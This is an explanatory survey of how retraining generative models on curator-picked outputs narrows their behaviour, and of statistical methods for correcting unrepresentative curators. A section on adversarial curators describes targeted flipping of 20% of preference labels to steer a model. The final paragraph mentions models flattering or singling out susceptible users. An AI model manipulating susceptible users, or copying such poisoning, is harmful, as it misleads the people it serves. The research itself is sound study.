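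p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) × H_t(x)

where

H_t(x) = average of K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r for the other K − 1 candidates)

and the average is over the other candidates the model might produce. H is above 1 for outputs that curators pick more often than chance, and below 1 for the rest. It can't exceed K, so a small candidate set limits how much one round can change.

In the running example, curators choose style A in 60% of the pairs that contain one reply in each style. Suppose the starting model writes A half the time and shows two replies at once. A quarter of the pairs are then both A, a quarter are both B, and half are mixed. A's share of the picks is 25% + 50% × 60% = 55%. In general, if A's share is a, its share in the next round is

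a² + 2a(1 − a) × 0.6 = a + 0.2a(1 − a)

The second round raises A's share from 55% to 60%. It reaches 74% after five rounds and 89% after ten, and approaches 100% without reaching it. Once B is rare, its share shrinks by about a fifth each round.

The curators' preference stays at 60% throughout, but they have fewer chances to act on it because each new model produces fewer mixed pairs. Self-selection determines which style takes over, since if the whole public had chosen, A would have won 34% of mixed pairs and fallen to about 2.5% of replies after ten rounds.

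The loop can also make a rare style common. A style that starts at 4% of replies and wins 60% of its comparisons takes 17 rounds to reach 50%.

Retraining on curated outputs requires only supervised fine-tuning on the replies curators pick, with no reward model or rejected replies. One batch changes a model only a little, but Ferbach and colleagues show that repeated rounds of curation and retraining amount to optimising for the curators' preferences.

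### Why expected reward rises and its variance vanishes

Ferbach and colleagues measure reward by the average of e^r over the model's outputs. Its average under the new model equals the average of e^r × H under the old one. H has a mean of 1, because the new probabilities must add up to 1, so the covariance rule used earlier for self-selection gives

new average = old average + Cov(e^r, H)

H is larger for outputs with higher scores, so the covariance is positive unless every output has the same score. The paper gives a minimum for the increase:

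increase ≥ ((K − 1) / K) × Var(e^r) / e^r\*

where r\* is the highest score among the outputs the starting model can produce. In the example, we can set e^r to 1 for B and 1.5 for A. At the start the average is 1.25 and the variance is 0.0625, so the average must rise by at least 0.021. It actually rises by 0.025.

The average can never exceed e^r\*, so its increases have to shrink toward zero, and the variance has to shrink with them. In the end, all the remaining outputs have the same score, the highest available.

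If two kinds of reply tie exactly for first place, both survive in the proportions in which the starting model produced them. But any difference in their scores, however small, eventually eliminates the lower-scoring kind.

A rising reward is an improvement for the curators, but not necessarily for the public. In the running example, the reward approaches its maximum as the model stops writing in the style that 66% of the public prefers.

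### Many candidates, and the link to RLHF

When K is very large, H simplifies to e^r(x) divided by its average. Each round then multiplies every output's probability by e^r(x) and rescales, so after t rounds

p_t(x) is proportional to p₀(x) × e^(t × r(x))

RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β gives probabilities proportional to p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β). This matches the result of t rounds of picking from a very large candidate set when β = 1/t, so ten rounds have the same effect as one run of RLHF at β = 0.1. In the example, each round multiplies A's odds by 1.5, so its share reaches 98% after ten rounds, as it did under RLHF.

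The model changes more slowly when there are fewer candidates to choose from. If A starts at 50%, one round of retraining raises its share to 55% with two candidates, 57.5% with four and 60% with very many.

| Round | Two candidates | Very many candidates | Two candidates, half reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 54% |
| 5 | 74% | 88% | 55% |
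| 10 | 89% | 98% | 55% |
| 20 | 99% | 99.97% | 55% |

The same formula applies if a company repeats RLHF instead of imitating the picks. If each version starts from the previous one and the KL penalty measures distance from that version, three runs at β = 0.1 have the combined effect of one run at β = 0.033, where the penalty is only a third as strong. Measuring distance from the original model would prevent this.

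### Mixing in reference data

The last column of the table shows a loop with reference data, a fixed body of data that developers mix in at every round. It is usually human-made, though it can also consist of outputs saved from the first model. If it makes up a share α of the training data, then

p_(t+1)(x) = α × p_ref(x) + (1 − α) × p_t(x) × H_t(x)

Suppose half of each round's data is reference data, split evenly between A and B. A's next share is

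0.25 + 0.5 × (a + 0.2a(1 − a))

Setting this equal to a gives a² + 4a − 2.5 = 0, so A's share settles at √6.5 − 2, or about 55%. At that share, curators raise it in each round by as much as the reference data lower it.

| Share of reference data | Where A settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 50.6% |

With only two styles, any amount of evenly split reference data prevents B from disappearing, but keeping the model close to an even split takes a lot of it. With 10% reference data, A's share still ends up well above 60%, the proportion of comparisons it wins.

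The composition of the reference data matters just as much. If half the training data is reference data that matches the public's 34% preference for A, the model settles at 38% A. If that half instead comes from volunteers who write in style A 80% of the time, the model settles at 83%. Reference data pulls the model toward the style of the people who wrote it, who may be as self-selected as the curators.

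Ferbach and colleagues prove that a loop that starts from the reference distribution still ends up with a higher reward than the reference data. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move if α, the share of reference data, is greater than (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of candidates. The condition requires a share above half with two candidates, three-quarters with four, and 90% with ten. It is sufficient but not necessary, since the two-style example settles with far less reference data.

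### Ferbach and colleagues' image experiments

To test the theory, Ferbach and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 images. An image classifier, used in place of human curators, kept 2,500 of them by repeatedly picking one from a set of K.

When the score depended on the classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, the model moved toward producing only airplanes over ten rounds. The theory predicts this for a curator who openly prefers one class.

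The next experiment is more relevant to chat data. The score was now the classifier's confidence in its most likely class, so the curator had no stated preference between classes. The classes still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some than others. Something similar could happen with text. If curators prefer clear, confident replies, and a model states some positions more clearly than others, it could drift toward those positions even if no curator prefers the positions themselves.

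When real images made up two-thirds of each round's data, the classes stayed roughly equal. The average reward rose and then levelled off. The researchers plotted one run of each experiment, and three repeated runs gave similar results.

### Curators who differ

The basic loop assumes that everyone picks according to the same scores. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) add a random fluctuation to each candidate's score to represent differences between people and inconsistency within one person. They prove that the loop still converges when the model is retrained only on curated outputs. The surviving outputs are those with the highest Q(x), the average of e^(score + fluctuation).

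With a finite candidate set, the proof requires the fluctuations to have the same distribution for every output, so no style can divide people more than another. With an infinite set, the proof drops this requirement, and strong feelings then count for more. Suppose everyone gives A a score of 1, while half of people give B a score of 2 and the other half strongly dislike it and give it −1. B has the lower average score, 0.5, but it takes over because its Q is about 3.9, compared with 2.7 for A.

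The model also treats the fluctuations of different candidates as independent. But a person who loves long replies will probably like every long reply on the screen, so the model doesn't quite describe groups with lasting tastes. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, give a formula for such groups but leave its analysis to future work. A simple case suggests that the size of the candidate set could matter.

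Suppose 60% of curators favour A by odds of 4 to 1, and the other 40% favour B by the same odds. With two candidate replies, A wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% of mixed pairs and eventually takes over. With four candidates, B survives. Once B is rare, its supporters still have a good chance of picking it from a set that contains one B reply, so B's share grows by about 10% a round. With very many candidates, B settles at a third of all replies. Voting sites that show only two replies may therefore be worse at preserving minority tastes than products that show four, although larger sets speed up the feedback loop when everyone shares the same taste.

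Zhao and colleagues also examine the effect of small errors in the scores. Without reference data, a tiny error can completely change the final result. A ends up with all the replies if it wins 51% of mixed pairs, and with none if it wins 49%. But at 51%, A needs about 110 rounds to grow from half of the replies to 90%, so the instability would hardly show in the first few versions of a model.

When the share of reference data is above the same threshold of (K − 1)/K, the loop converges to a single point from any start, and small errors in the scores have limited effects. For example, with two candidates and 60% reference data, changing every score by at most 0.1 can shift at most 10% of the model's output from one kind to another. With 75% reference data, the limit is 2.5%.

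It isn't clear whether the threshold reflects a real change in behaviour. It rises toward 100% as the candidate set grows. Yet for an infinite set, Zhao and colleagues prove convergence with any positive amount of reference data, provided the data come from the starting model and that model sometimes produces the highest-scoring outputs. They don't establish what happens below the threshold when the set is finite.

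### Curators who mislead on purpose

Some curators may deliberately pick bad outputs, perhaps to damage a competitor's product. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add a fraction of malicious curators who follow a different set of scores. The loop still moves toward what genuine users want if those scores are positively correlated with genuine users' scores, but the reward may fall or fluctuate if the correlation is negative.

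In the running example, suppose the malicious curators always choose B from a mixed pair. If they make up a fraction φ of all curators, A wins 0.6 × (1 − φ) of mixed pairs. Once φ exceeds one-sixth, A wins less than half and begins to disappear. The formula has no term for motive, so enthusiasts who sincerely prefer a style that most people dislike have the same effect as saboteurs.

Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and curators kept 25,000. The simulated users preferred lower-numbered classes, starting with airplanes. With honest curation, the CIFAR-10 model produced more and more airplanes. When an attacker chose which 20% of the preference labels to reverse, the model produced mostly the three least popular classes. Reversing 20% at random did less damage and gave less consistent results. The CIFAR-100 model also moved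 toward unpopular classes under the targeted attack.

These results suggest that the share of bad votes is a poor guide to the harm they do. A developer who finds that one in five sampled votes is wrong would need to know whether the errors are random or all in the same direction. Wei and Zhang warn that a filter that removes unusual votes, like the one for careless users, could also remove genuine minority preferences.

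Adding real images kept the class proportions closer to those of the real data, but didn't bring back the classes that users preferred. In the running example, reference data similarly limit the damage from misleading votes without restoring the information those votes replaced. If 30% of curators always choose B and half the training data is evenly split reference data, A settles at 46% instead of disappearing, but honest curators would have brought it to 55%.

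### Models that train on each other's outputs

A model may also learn from other models' outputs. LMSYS, for example, trained Vicuna on shared ChatGPT conversations. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that repeatedly train on a mixture of real data, their own outputs and each other's. Each model has its own users, who may want different things. Alignment here means the average score a model's own users would give its outputs on a fixed set of test prompts.

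More curation moves a single model closer to what its curators want, but when there are two models, it can move a model further away. The simplest reason is that the extra curated data may include the other model's outputs, chosen to suit that model's users. For example, a developer who adds 2,000 curated chats, most of them from a rival's product, mostly adds the preferences of the rival's users.

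There is also a less obvious route. Even if the new data initially push a model in the right direction, the change affects the other model, whose outputs then come back as training data. For small changes in the amount of curation, Zhang, Wei and Zhang express the final effect as proportional to

(direction that raises alignment) · S × (direction in which the curated data push)

The dot is an inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree. The matrix S describes how the pair of models responds once all the feedback between them is included. If S rotates the push far enough, an initially helpful change becomes harmful.

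The paper's worked example has a text model and an image model, each described by two numbers. More curated text initially improves the text model's alignment by one unit, but lowers it by half a unit at the calculated final resting point. With the numbers chosen, however, the models would never reach that point, because a small deviation can grow by about 64% and reverse direction each time it passes through both models. The example shows how the algebra can turn an initial gain into a loss, but not that a stable pair of models would behave this way.

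A simulation with 24 numbers for each model gives better support. More curation for one model also helped the other when the models influenced each other weakly. When the influence was strong, more curation for the first model reduced the second's alignment, even though the initial push was still helpful.

The researchers also trained two image generators on CIFAR-10. One model's simulated users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Each model began with 8,000 training images per round, half real and half curated. The researchers then gave the warm-colour model another 2,000 curated images. This improved its alignment in the settings where at most 30% of its synthetic images came from the other model, but its alignment fell in one setting with a larger share. The extra images also reduced the proportion of real images from 50% to 40%, which might account for some of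 the effect.

Zhang, Wei and Zhang prove that if both models train on enough real data, they converge to a single stable pair. Above that threshold, the difference in alignment from a model trained only on real data is at most proportional to the share of synthetic data. But the image experiment shows that stability doesn't guarantee that curation helps.

One test with language models used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. One learned to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts, and each trained entirely on data from the other. Each model's score on its own task barely changed, but rose when it received the kind of text that the other normally handled. A developer who tested only the intended task would have missed how much the models were changing.

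### Tastes that follow the model

People may come to like what they see often. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated AI assistant shifted people's views on the topic. They therefore let the curators' tastes change after each round:

new taste = (1 − δ) × old taste + δ × (average features of the new model's outputs)

The features might describe topic or tone. An output's score depends on how well they match current tastes, and δ sets how quickly those tastes change.

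This can let the kind of reply that is more common at the start take over, even if curators initially prefer another. In a simplified version of the running example, suppose the model already writes A 80% of the time, but curators choose A in only 45% of mixed pairs. If their taste never changes, A falls to 60% of replies after ten rounds and eventually disappears. Now suppose that seeing mostly A changes their taste, so that the 45% moves a tenth of the way toward A's share of replies in each round. By the second round, curators choose A in slightly more than half of mixed pairs. After ten rounds, they choose it in 72% of them, and the model writes it 96% of the time.

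A developer who looked only at the final votes would conclude that the model was giving people what they wanted. To find out that the model had changed their preferences, the developer would need votes cast before these people used the model, or votes from similar people who never used it.

Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, the loop can settle on any single output. They also prove that an output locks in if it starts with a large enough lead and curators' tastes are already close to it. For outputs with no features in common, this guarantee applies only if one of them already makes up more than 87.5% of what the model produces. An output with a smaller lead can also lock in, as the example shows, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

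With enough reference data, the loop reaches the same final state wherever it starts. In the simplified example, this happens once evenly split reference data make up a third of the total. With 20% reference data, A's share still ends up at either 85% or 15%, depending on the start. With 50%, A's share and the curators' preference for A both settle at 50%. The reference data in this example prevent lock-in partly by changing what people like, so whoever chooses the data also influences the public's taste.

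The general condition Wei and colleagues prove is far stricter. At their experimental setting, it requires curated outputs to make up less than one part in ten billion of the training data. They acknowledge that its constants are worst cases. Their experiments use at least 10% curated outputs, well outside the range the theorem covers, so they test whether reference data work in practice.

In the main experiment, an image generator produced 10,000 candidates per round and a simulated user selected 5,000. When the user initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. When 90% of the data was reference data, both versions stayed close to an even mix of classes. At 50%, airplanes levelled off at about half of the images.

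The text experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and AG News, a collection of 127,600 news texts in four categories. In each round, the model wrote 5,000 texts and the simulated user selected 2,500. An initial preference for sports raised the share of sports texts above 90% by the tenth round. Reference data again reduced the effect, but the pattern was less clear than with images. Even when the training data consisted only of reference texts divided evenly among the four categories, GPT-2 didn't write the categories equally often, and the proportions went up and down between rounds.

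These experiments show that curation can narrow a model's outputs, but they provide little evidence about the effect of changing tastes. The simulated users preferred airplanes, cats or sports from the beginning, so the loop would have favoured those classes even if tastes had stayed fixed. Tastes also moved only 1% of the way toward the model's outputs in each round, or at most 18% over 20 rounds. When this rate was raised to 30%, airplanes took over more slowly, because the early models still produced a mixture and weakened the users' preference. Isolating lock-in would require starting with a model that favours one class and users who slightly prefer another.

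Wei and colleagues also worked out how to choose reference data at the lowest cost. In one test, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the images. Evenly mixed reference data did not achieve this when it made up 50% of the training data. A designed set succeeded at 33%, but cost slightly more because it consisted almost entirely of the four protected classes, to which the researchers had assigned higher collection costs. Preserving what curators neglect may therefore require reference data that deliberately over-represents it. On news texts, the method produced 14% world news, just short of the 15% target, even though 90% of the training data was reference data.

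### How far the results apply to chat models

These results assume that a model copies its training data more faithfully than chat models do, and in most of the proofs the new model matches the distribution of the picks exactly. Developers have a limited number of picks, so rare replies can be left out by chance. If a kind of reply appears once in 10,000, a random sample of 2,500 will miss it 78% of the time. The next model might still produce it by generalising from similar replies, or might stop producing it even though nobody disliked it. GPT-2's uneven output shows that training can also change the mixture in ways that no curator chose.

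Users of a chat product rate few replies, so curated replies are likely to be a small part of the training data there too. If a developer trained on all of a model's replies and curators had picked only 3% of them, A in the running example would need about 68 rounds to grow from 50% to 60%, compared with two when every reply is a pick. If the developer discarded all unrated replies, A would grow at the faster rate again.

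Companies also change many things between model versions besides the curated outputs. They may start from a newly pretrained model, write new rules for annotators or combine several rewards, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update. Each of these changes can interrupt the feedback loop or redirect it. New pretraining text might act as reference data, unless it consists largely of AI outputs that people have already selected and posted. Ferbach and colleagues cite research showing that LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web, already contained synthetic images.

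The theories also leave out the possibility that people stop using the model, which could make the loop stronger. If users who prefer B leave as A becomes more common, the remaining curators will choose A more often. The votes would then look as though tastes had changed, even if nobody had changed their mind. Reference data could keep the model producing some B replies, but the people who left might never see them.

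All the experiments in these five papers took place in the laboratory and used classifiers or formulas in place of human curators. Meta's series of character chatbots comes closer to a real feedback loop, but users' reactions were only a small part of the training, so their effect over successive rounds can't be isolated.

Image datasets provide evidence that the steps needed for this feedback loop occur outside the laboratory, but they do not show its long-term effect. People rated AI images for the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions dataset, and developers used those ratings to train a reward model that selected images for a second dataset, LAION-Aesthetics. According to Ferbach and colleagues, the documentation for the ratings warns that the raters lacked diversity and came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Their tastes could therefore influence image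 generators they had never used.

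## Ways to correct for who curates, and their limits

Developers who know that their curators are unusual can recruit different people, weight the current curators' votes differently, or train toward something other than the average vote. Each method needs information about curators, and public voting sites collect little of it.

### Quotas and limits on each person's weight

A quota sets how many people from each group take part. Xu and colleagues advise developers to define the population they want to represent, set quotas for its groups, and recruit through several channels to reach people any one channel would miss. Quotas balance the traits they cover, but people still self-select within each group. The older people in HUMAINE, for example, had all signed up for paid tasks online.

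Quotas on several traits also quickly shrink the usable pool of volunteers. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried to draw a panel resembling US adults from the 1,394 people with usable ratings in PRISM. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and let each category's share of the panel differ from its US share by up to a tenth of the US share. The largest panel that met the quotas had 145 people, who supplied 5,737 of the 57,750 comparisons. Only 56 of them were among PRISM's US participants, and people from other countries with matching traits filled the remaining places.

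Developers can also limit each person's influence by capping the number of votes they can cast or by dividing the weight of each vote by the number that person cast. In the running example, enthusiasts are a tenth of the public but cast 45 times as many votes per head as other people. Suppose they are nine times as likely to join and vote five times as often once they do. Counting each participant once reduces the enthusiasts' share of the weight from five-sixths to half, and support for style A from 60% to 48%. Style A no longer wins, but its support is still 14 points higher than among the public.

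Such a limit requires lasting accounts, which compar:IA deliberately avoids. The limit also gives someone who cast one careless vote the same weight as someone who made forty careful comparisons.

### Post-stratification

Post-stratification reweights the people who did take part. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, give the weight for each member of a group as

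weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

In the running example, enthusiasts get a weight of 0.1 / (5/6) = 0.12 and everyone else gets 0.9 / (1/6) = 5.4. Support for A becomes 0.1 × 66% + 0.9 × 30% = 33.6%, which is the true figure.

The price is precision, because the result now depends mostly on the few votes from ordinary people. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula estimates how many equally weighted votes would carry the same information:

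effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Of 1,000 votes, about 833 come from enthusiasts and 167 from everyone else. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 4,872, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 4,872, or about 205. The margin of error on A's support grows from about 3 points to 6.5.

Collecting more votes from the same crowd recovers this precision slowly. Another 833 votes from enthusiasts would add less than one vote to the effective sample size, while another 167 from ordinary people would double it to about 410. If a group cast no votes, weighting could not recover its opinion.

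Reweighting also doesn't stop training from exaggerating the result. At β = 0.1, a model trained on the reweighted votes almost never writes A, although 34% of people prefer it.

### The Xbox election polls

The best evidence that reweighting can correct a self-selected sample comes from election polling. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used a poll that ran on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform for the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Anyone on the platform could answer once a day, and 345,858 people gave 750,148 interviews. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

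At their first interview, respondents gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Each combination of these traits forms a cell, such as white male college graduates under 30 in Ohio who are moderate Democrats and voted for Obama. There were only about two respondents for each of the 176,256 cells, far too few to average the answers cell by cell.

Wang and colleagues therefore used multilevel regression. The model estimates an effect for each trait, pulls effects estimated from little data toward the average, and combines them to predict support in every cell, including empty ones. It can estimate the views of older women in Ohio partly from older women elsewhere and other voters in Ohio. The researchers then weighted each cell by its share of the electorate, using 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters.

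The day before the election, the corrected estimate was 0.6 percentage points from the actual result. The median error across the states and Washington, DC was 1.8 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, who are unlikely to be reached through a games console, the estimate of Obama's support was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll. The analysis appeared after the election, but its weights came from 2008, so in principle the researchers could have made the same estimates at the time. Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild (2017) later reported in *Non-Representative Surveys* that their forecasts from a single poll of this type were at least as accurate as averages of traditional public polls.

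The Xbox data also showed that a crowd's opinions can seem to change when only its membership has changed. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that much of the apparent movement in the polls came from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates. The same effect could occur on a voting site after a product launch or a viral video, and without records of who voted, the site's operators would have trouble telling a change in taste from a change of audience.

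### Why chatbot votes are harder to correct

The Xbox researchers knew each respondent's party and previous vote, which are closely related to the next vote, and they knew from exit polls how common each answer was in the electorate. Chatbot developers have no equivalent, because nobody has population-wide data on how many people like headings or which replies the public preferred in the past.

Age and sex are easier to collect, but weighting by them may correct little of the bias. Suppose under-35s are 40% of the public in the running example, and 17.5% of them are enthusiasts, compared with 5% of older people. As before, enthusiasts are a tenth of the public and vote 45 times as often as everyone else. Weighting the votes by age lowers A's support only from 60% to 58%, when the true figure is 34%, because enthusiasts still cast most of the votes within each age group.

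Post-stratification assumes that the people who take part resemble those in the same cell who don't. This was reasonable for Xbox players grouped by party, state and previous vote, but it is much less reasonable when cells are based only on age and sex, because a 30-year-old woman who spends her evenings comparing chatbots may not share the preferences of other women her age. A site could ask how often people use AI and why they came to the site, but it would also need a representative survey to find out how common each answer is among the public.

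Pollsters can also check their corrections against election results, but chatbot developers have no equivalent. If two ways of weighting the same votes favour different replies, more votes from the site can't settle which is right. A developer could ask a random sample of people to judge some of the same replies, but reweighting was supposed to make recruiting a representative group unnecessary.

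### Tests on AI data

Eckman and colleagues tested reweighting on offensive-language labels in a simulation where they knew the right answer. They took 3,000 tweets and simulated labels from two equally common types of people, one more likely than the other to call a tweet offensive. They removed half of the labels from the more easily offended type, leaving three per tweet against six from the other type. To correct for this, they duplicated those three labels, so both types again had six.

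A classifier trained on the corrected labels predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a balanced sample, and better than one trained on the uncorrected labels. Scores for simple yes-or-no predictions barely differed, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was much rarer, the correction didn't help overall, although there were signs that it helped on tweets people disagreed about.

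The simulated conditions were favourable, since group membership explained all the systematic differences between people and the researchers knew everyone's group. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the traits used are related to the labels, and that real annotators sometimes misreport their traits. Copying labels also adds no information, and by Kish's formula the 12 labels on each corrected tweet have an effective sample size of eight.

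Sana and colleagues tested quotas and weighting on real preference data. They used DPO to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B on all of PRISM's comparisons, on only the 145-person panel's comparisons, or on the full set weighted by person. Each person's weight was their chance of selection in a lottery over panels that met the quotas. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles. These principles came from a separate exercise in which about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on rules for AI.

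The panel-trained model beat the model trained on everyone in 61.8% of comparisons, and the weighted model beat it in 52.0%. Smaller Llama models ranked in the same order. These results suggest that a more representative sample can help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Sana and colleagues prove that the objective for weighted training equals the objective for training on a panel, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. Better representation therefore can't easily explain why the panel did so much better than the weights. They trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. They also made about 20 training passes over the panel's small dataset, compared with two over the full set. When they shortened the panel's training so that the overall change in the model was similar in both cases, the panel still did better, by a slightly smaller margin.

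Even the weighted model's two-point advantage has more than one possible cause, because the weighting also removed the extra influence that ordinary training gave to people who made more comparisons. An AI judge scored all the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that Americans would prefer the weighted model's answers.

HUMAINE applied post-stratification only to its ranking of models. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that traits they left out, such as gender and education, might reveal further differences.

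### The privacy cost

Collecting more detail about curators allows a developer to correct better for who they are, but it also makes them easier to identify. The Xbox sample averaged about two respondents per cell, so many people must have been the only one with their combination of traits. If a combination like that were attached to a chat about an illness or a divorce, it could reveal who wrote the chat, even after software had removed names and addresses.

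Some of the most useful traits are also the most sensitive. Sana and colleagues used religion and ethnicity but warn of privacy risks and misuse. EU law gives special protection to data on religion, ethnic origin and political opinions. Eckman and colleagues add that even publishing only the weights may raise confidentiality concerns, since each weight depends on a person's traits.

Protecting annotators' privacy conflicts with giving outsiders the data they need to correct for who took part. Xu and colleagues want developers to release each annotator's individual choices so that others can study disagreement and correct for it. Because compar:IA's votes are anonymous, outsiders have no voter traits to weight them by. A developer could keep such traits private and publish only corrected totals, but outsiders would have to trust the correction.

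People can also refuse to answer. Sana and colleagues set no quota for "Prefer not to say", which is practical, but people who guard their privacy may want different things from a chatbot than people who answer.

### Requiring agreement across groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, corrects for an unbalanced crowd without asking about demographics. Users write short notes on misleading posts, and other users rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, an approach called bridging. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the core formula:

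predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how generous rater *u* is, and i_n is the helpfulness of note *n*. The factors f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a spectrum of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from past agreement among raters. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40, though the full system adds further checks.

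Suppose raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and μ + i_u is 0.4 for everyone. If the first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, then 0.4 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.4 + i_n − f_n = 0. This gives f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0.1, so X doesn't publish the note. If both camps rate another note 0.9, its i_n is 0.5, so X publishes it.

The first note would still score 0.1 if nine-tenths of its raters came from the camp that liked it, although its average rating would be 0.9. Bridging therefore removes much of the advantage of having more raters. In practice the algorithm also penalises large values, five times as heavily for i_n as for the viewpoint factors. As a result, it attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can and holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

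The method needs many people to rate the same items. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, the median note has 37 ratings, whereas most replies on Arena and compar:IA probably get one vote. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the effect of sparse ratings. When every rater judged every note, the algorithm left 1.3% of helpful notes unpublished. With ratings as sparse as on X, it left more than 40% unpublished, even when all the raters were honest. In another simulation, it broke down completely once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes.

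Agreement is also rarest on the most divisive subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of those about immigration. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in different languages, cites a report that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation did not win enough agreement. A chatbot trained only on replies that win such agreement would learn little about contested subjects and would probably keep whatever position it started with.

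Bridging corrects only for disagreements that the algorithm represents. X's algorithm places viewpoints on a single line, which mostly separates left from right. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the core model to 212.9 million ratings, they found a second line of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely split raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that caused little disagreement on the second line, but 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may be less helpful, and a stricter rule requiring agreement on both lines wouldn't publish them either.

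The raters are also volunteers, and a small minority of them cast most of the ratings. Agreement between left-wing and right-wing enthusiasts doesn't show what people who never rate notes would think.

### Training on cross-group agreement

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose training models on this kind of agreement. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would score a new note, then combine the predictions into an expected helpfulness score, i_n, to use as the reward in reinforcement learning. Because the reward model predicts the missing ratings, the method might also work for chats if there are enough shared ratings to learn from.

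Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could settle into a bland style that offends nobody, or learn to write notes that persuade both sides without being accurate. They suggest also rewarding new styles and approaches.

X has since trained a version of its Grok model on Community Notes data. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated writer that uses it. In June 2026 the writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved for publication. These results show that models can satisfy a bridging rule at scale. They don't show how much the training helped, because the writer also uses an ordinary Grok model, chooses promising posts, filters its drafts and deletes notes that get poor early ratings.

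A model may not need this training to appeal to both sides. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer from prompts, web search and quality filters, and compared its notes with human ones using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, its notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a simpler rule, max-min agreement, which ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least. Developers need to know the groups to apply it. In the running example, A's lowest support is 30%, among ordinary people, and B's is 34%, among enthusiasts, so B wins narrowly even though neither style pleases both groups. A style that 55% of each group liked would easily beat both, but only if someone included it among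 the candidates.

### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group instead of one for everybody. In the running example, the chatbot would then use style A for enthusiasts and style B for other people. Enthusiasts would get the style they prefer 66% of the time instead of 34%, and other people would still get theirs 70% of the time. The figure for the whole public would rise only from 66.4% to 69.6%, because enthusiasts are few and members of the same group still disagree.

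Adapting a chatbot's answers to each user's group protects small groups of voters from large ones, but it requires information about which group each user belongs to. Developers can ask users for this information, which extends the privacy risk from curators to everyone, or infer it from the conversation. Either way, a 60-year-old gets the answers that 60-year-olds typically prefer, even if their own preferences differ.

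If a chatbot has to behave the same way with everyone, developers can still train it for the group it serves worst. MaxMin-RLHF, a method Xu and colleagues cite, has this aim. If we measure satisfaction by how often people get the style they prefer, the best mixture in the running example is half A and half B, which satisfies each group 50% of the time. Enthusiasts gain, but average satisfaction falls from 66.4% to 50%, and the result depends heavily on which groups the developer chose to protect.

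Personal reward models avoid these group labels. They could give everyone the style they want, but most people rate too few replies to train a model of their own. A sensible system would start with the average taste and adjust it as a person's ratings arrive, much as the Xbox model filled in sparse cells. Someone who never rates anything would get replies suited to the average, which reflects the people who do. Personal rewards also do nothing to discourage flattery, and they make it easier for a model to treat susceptible users differently, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

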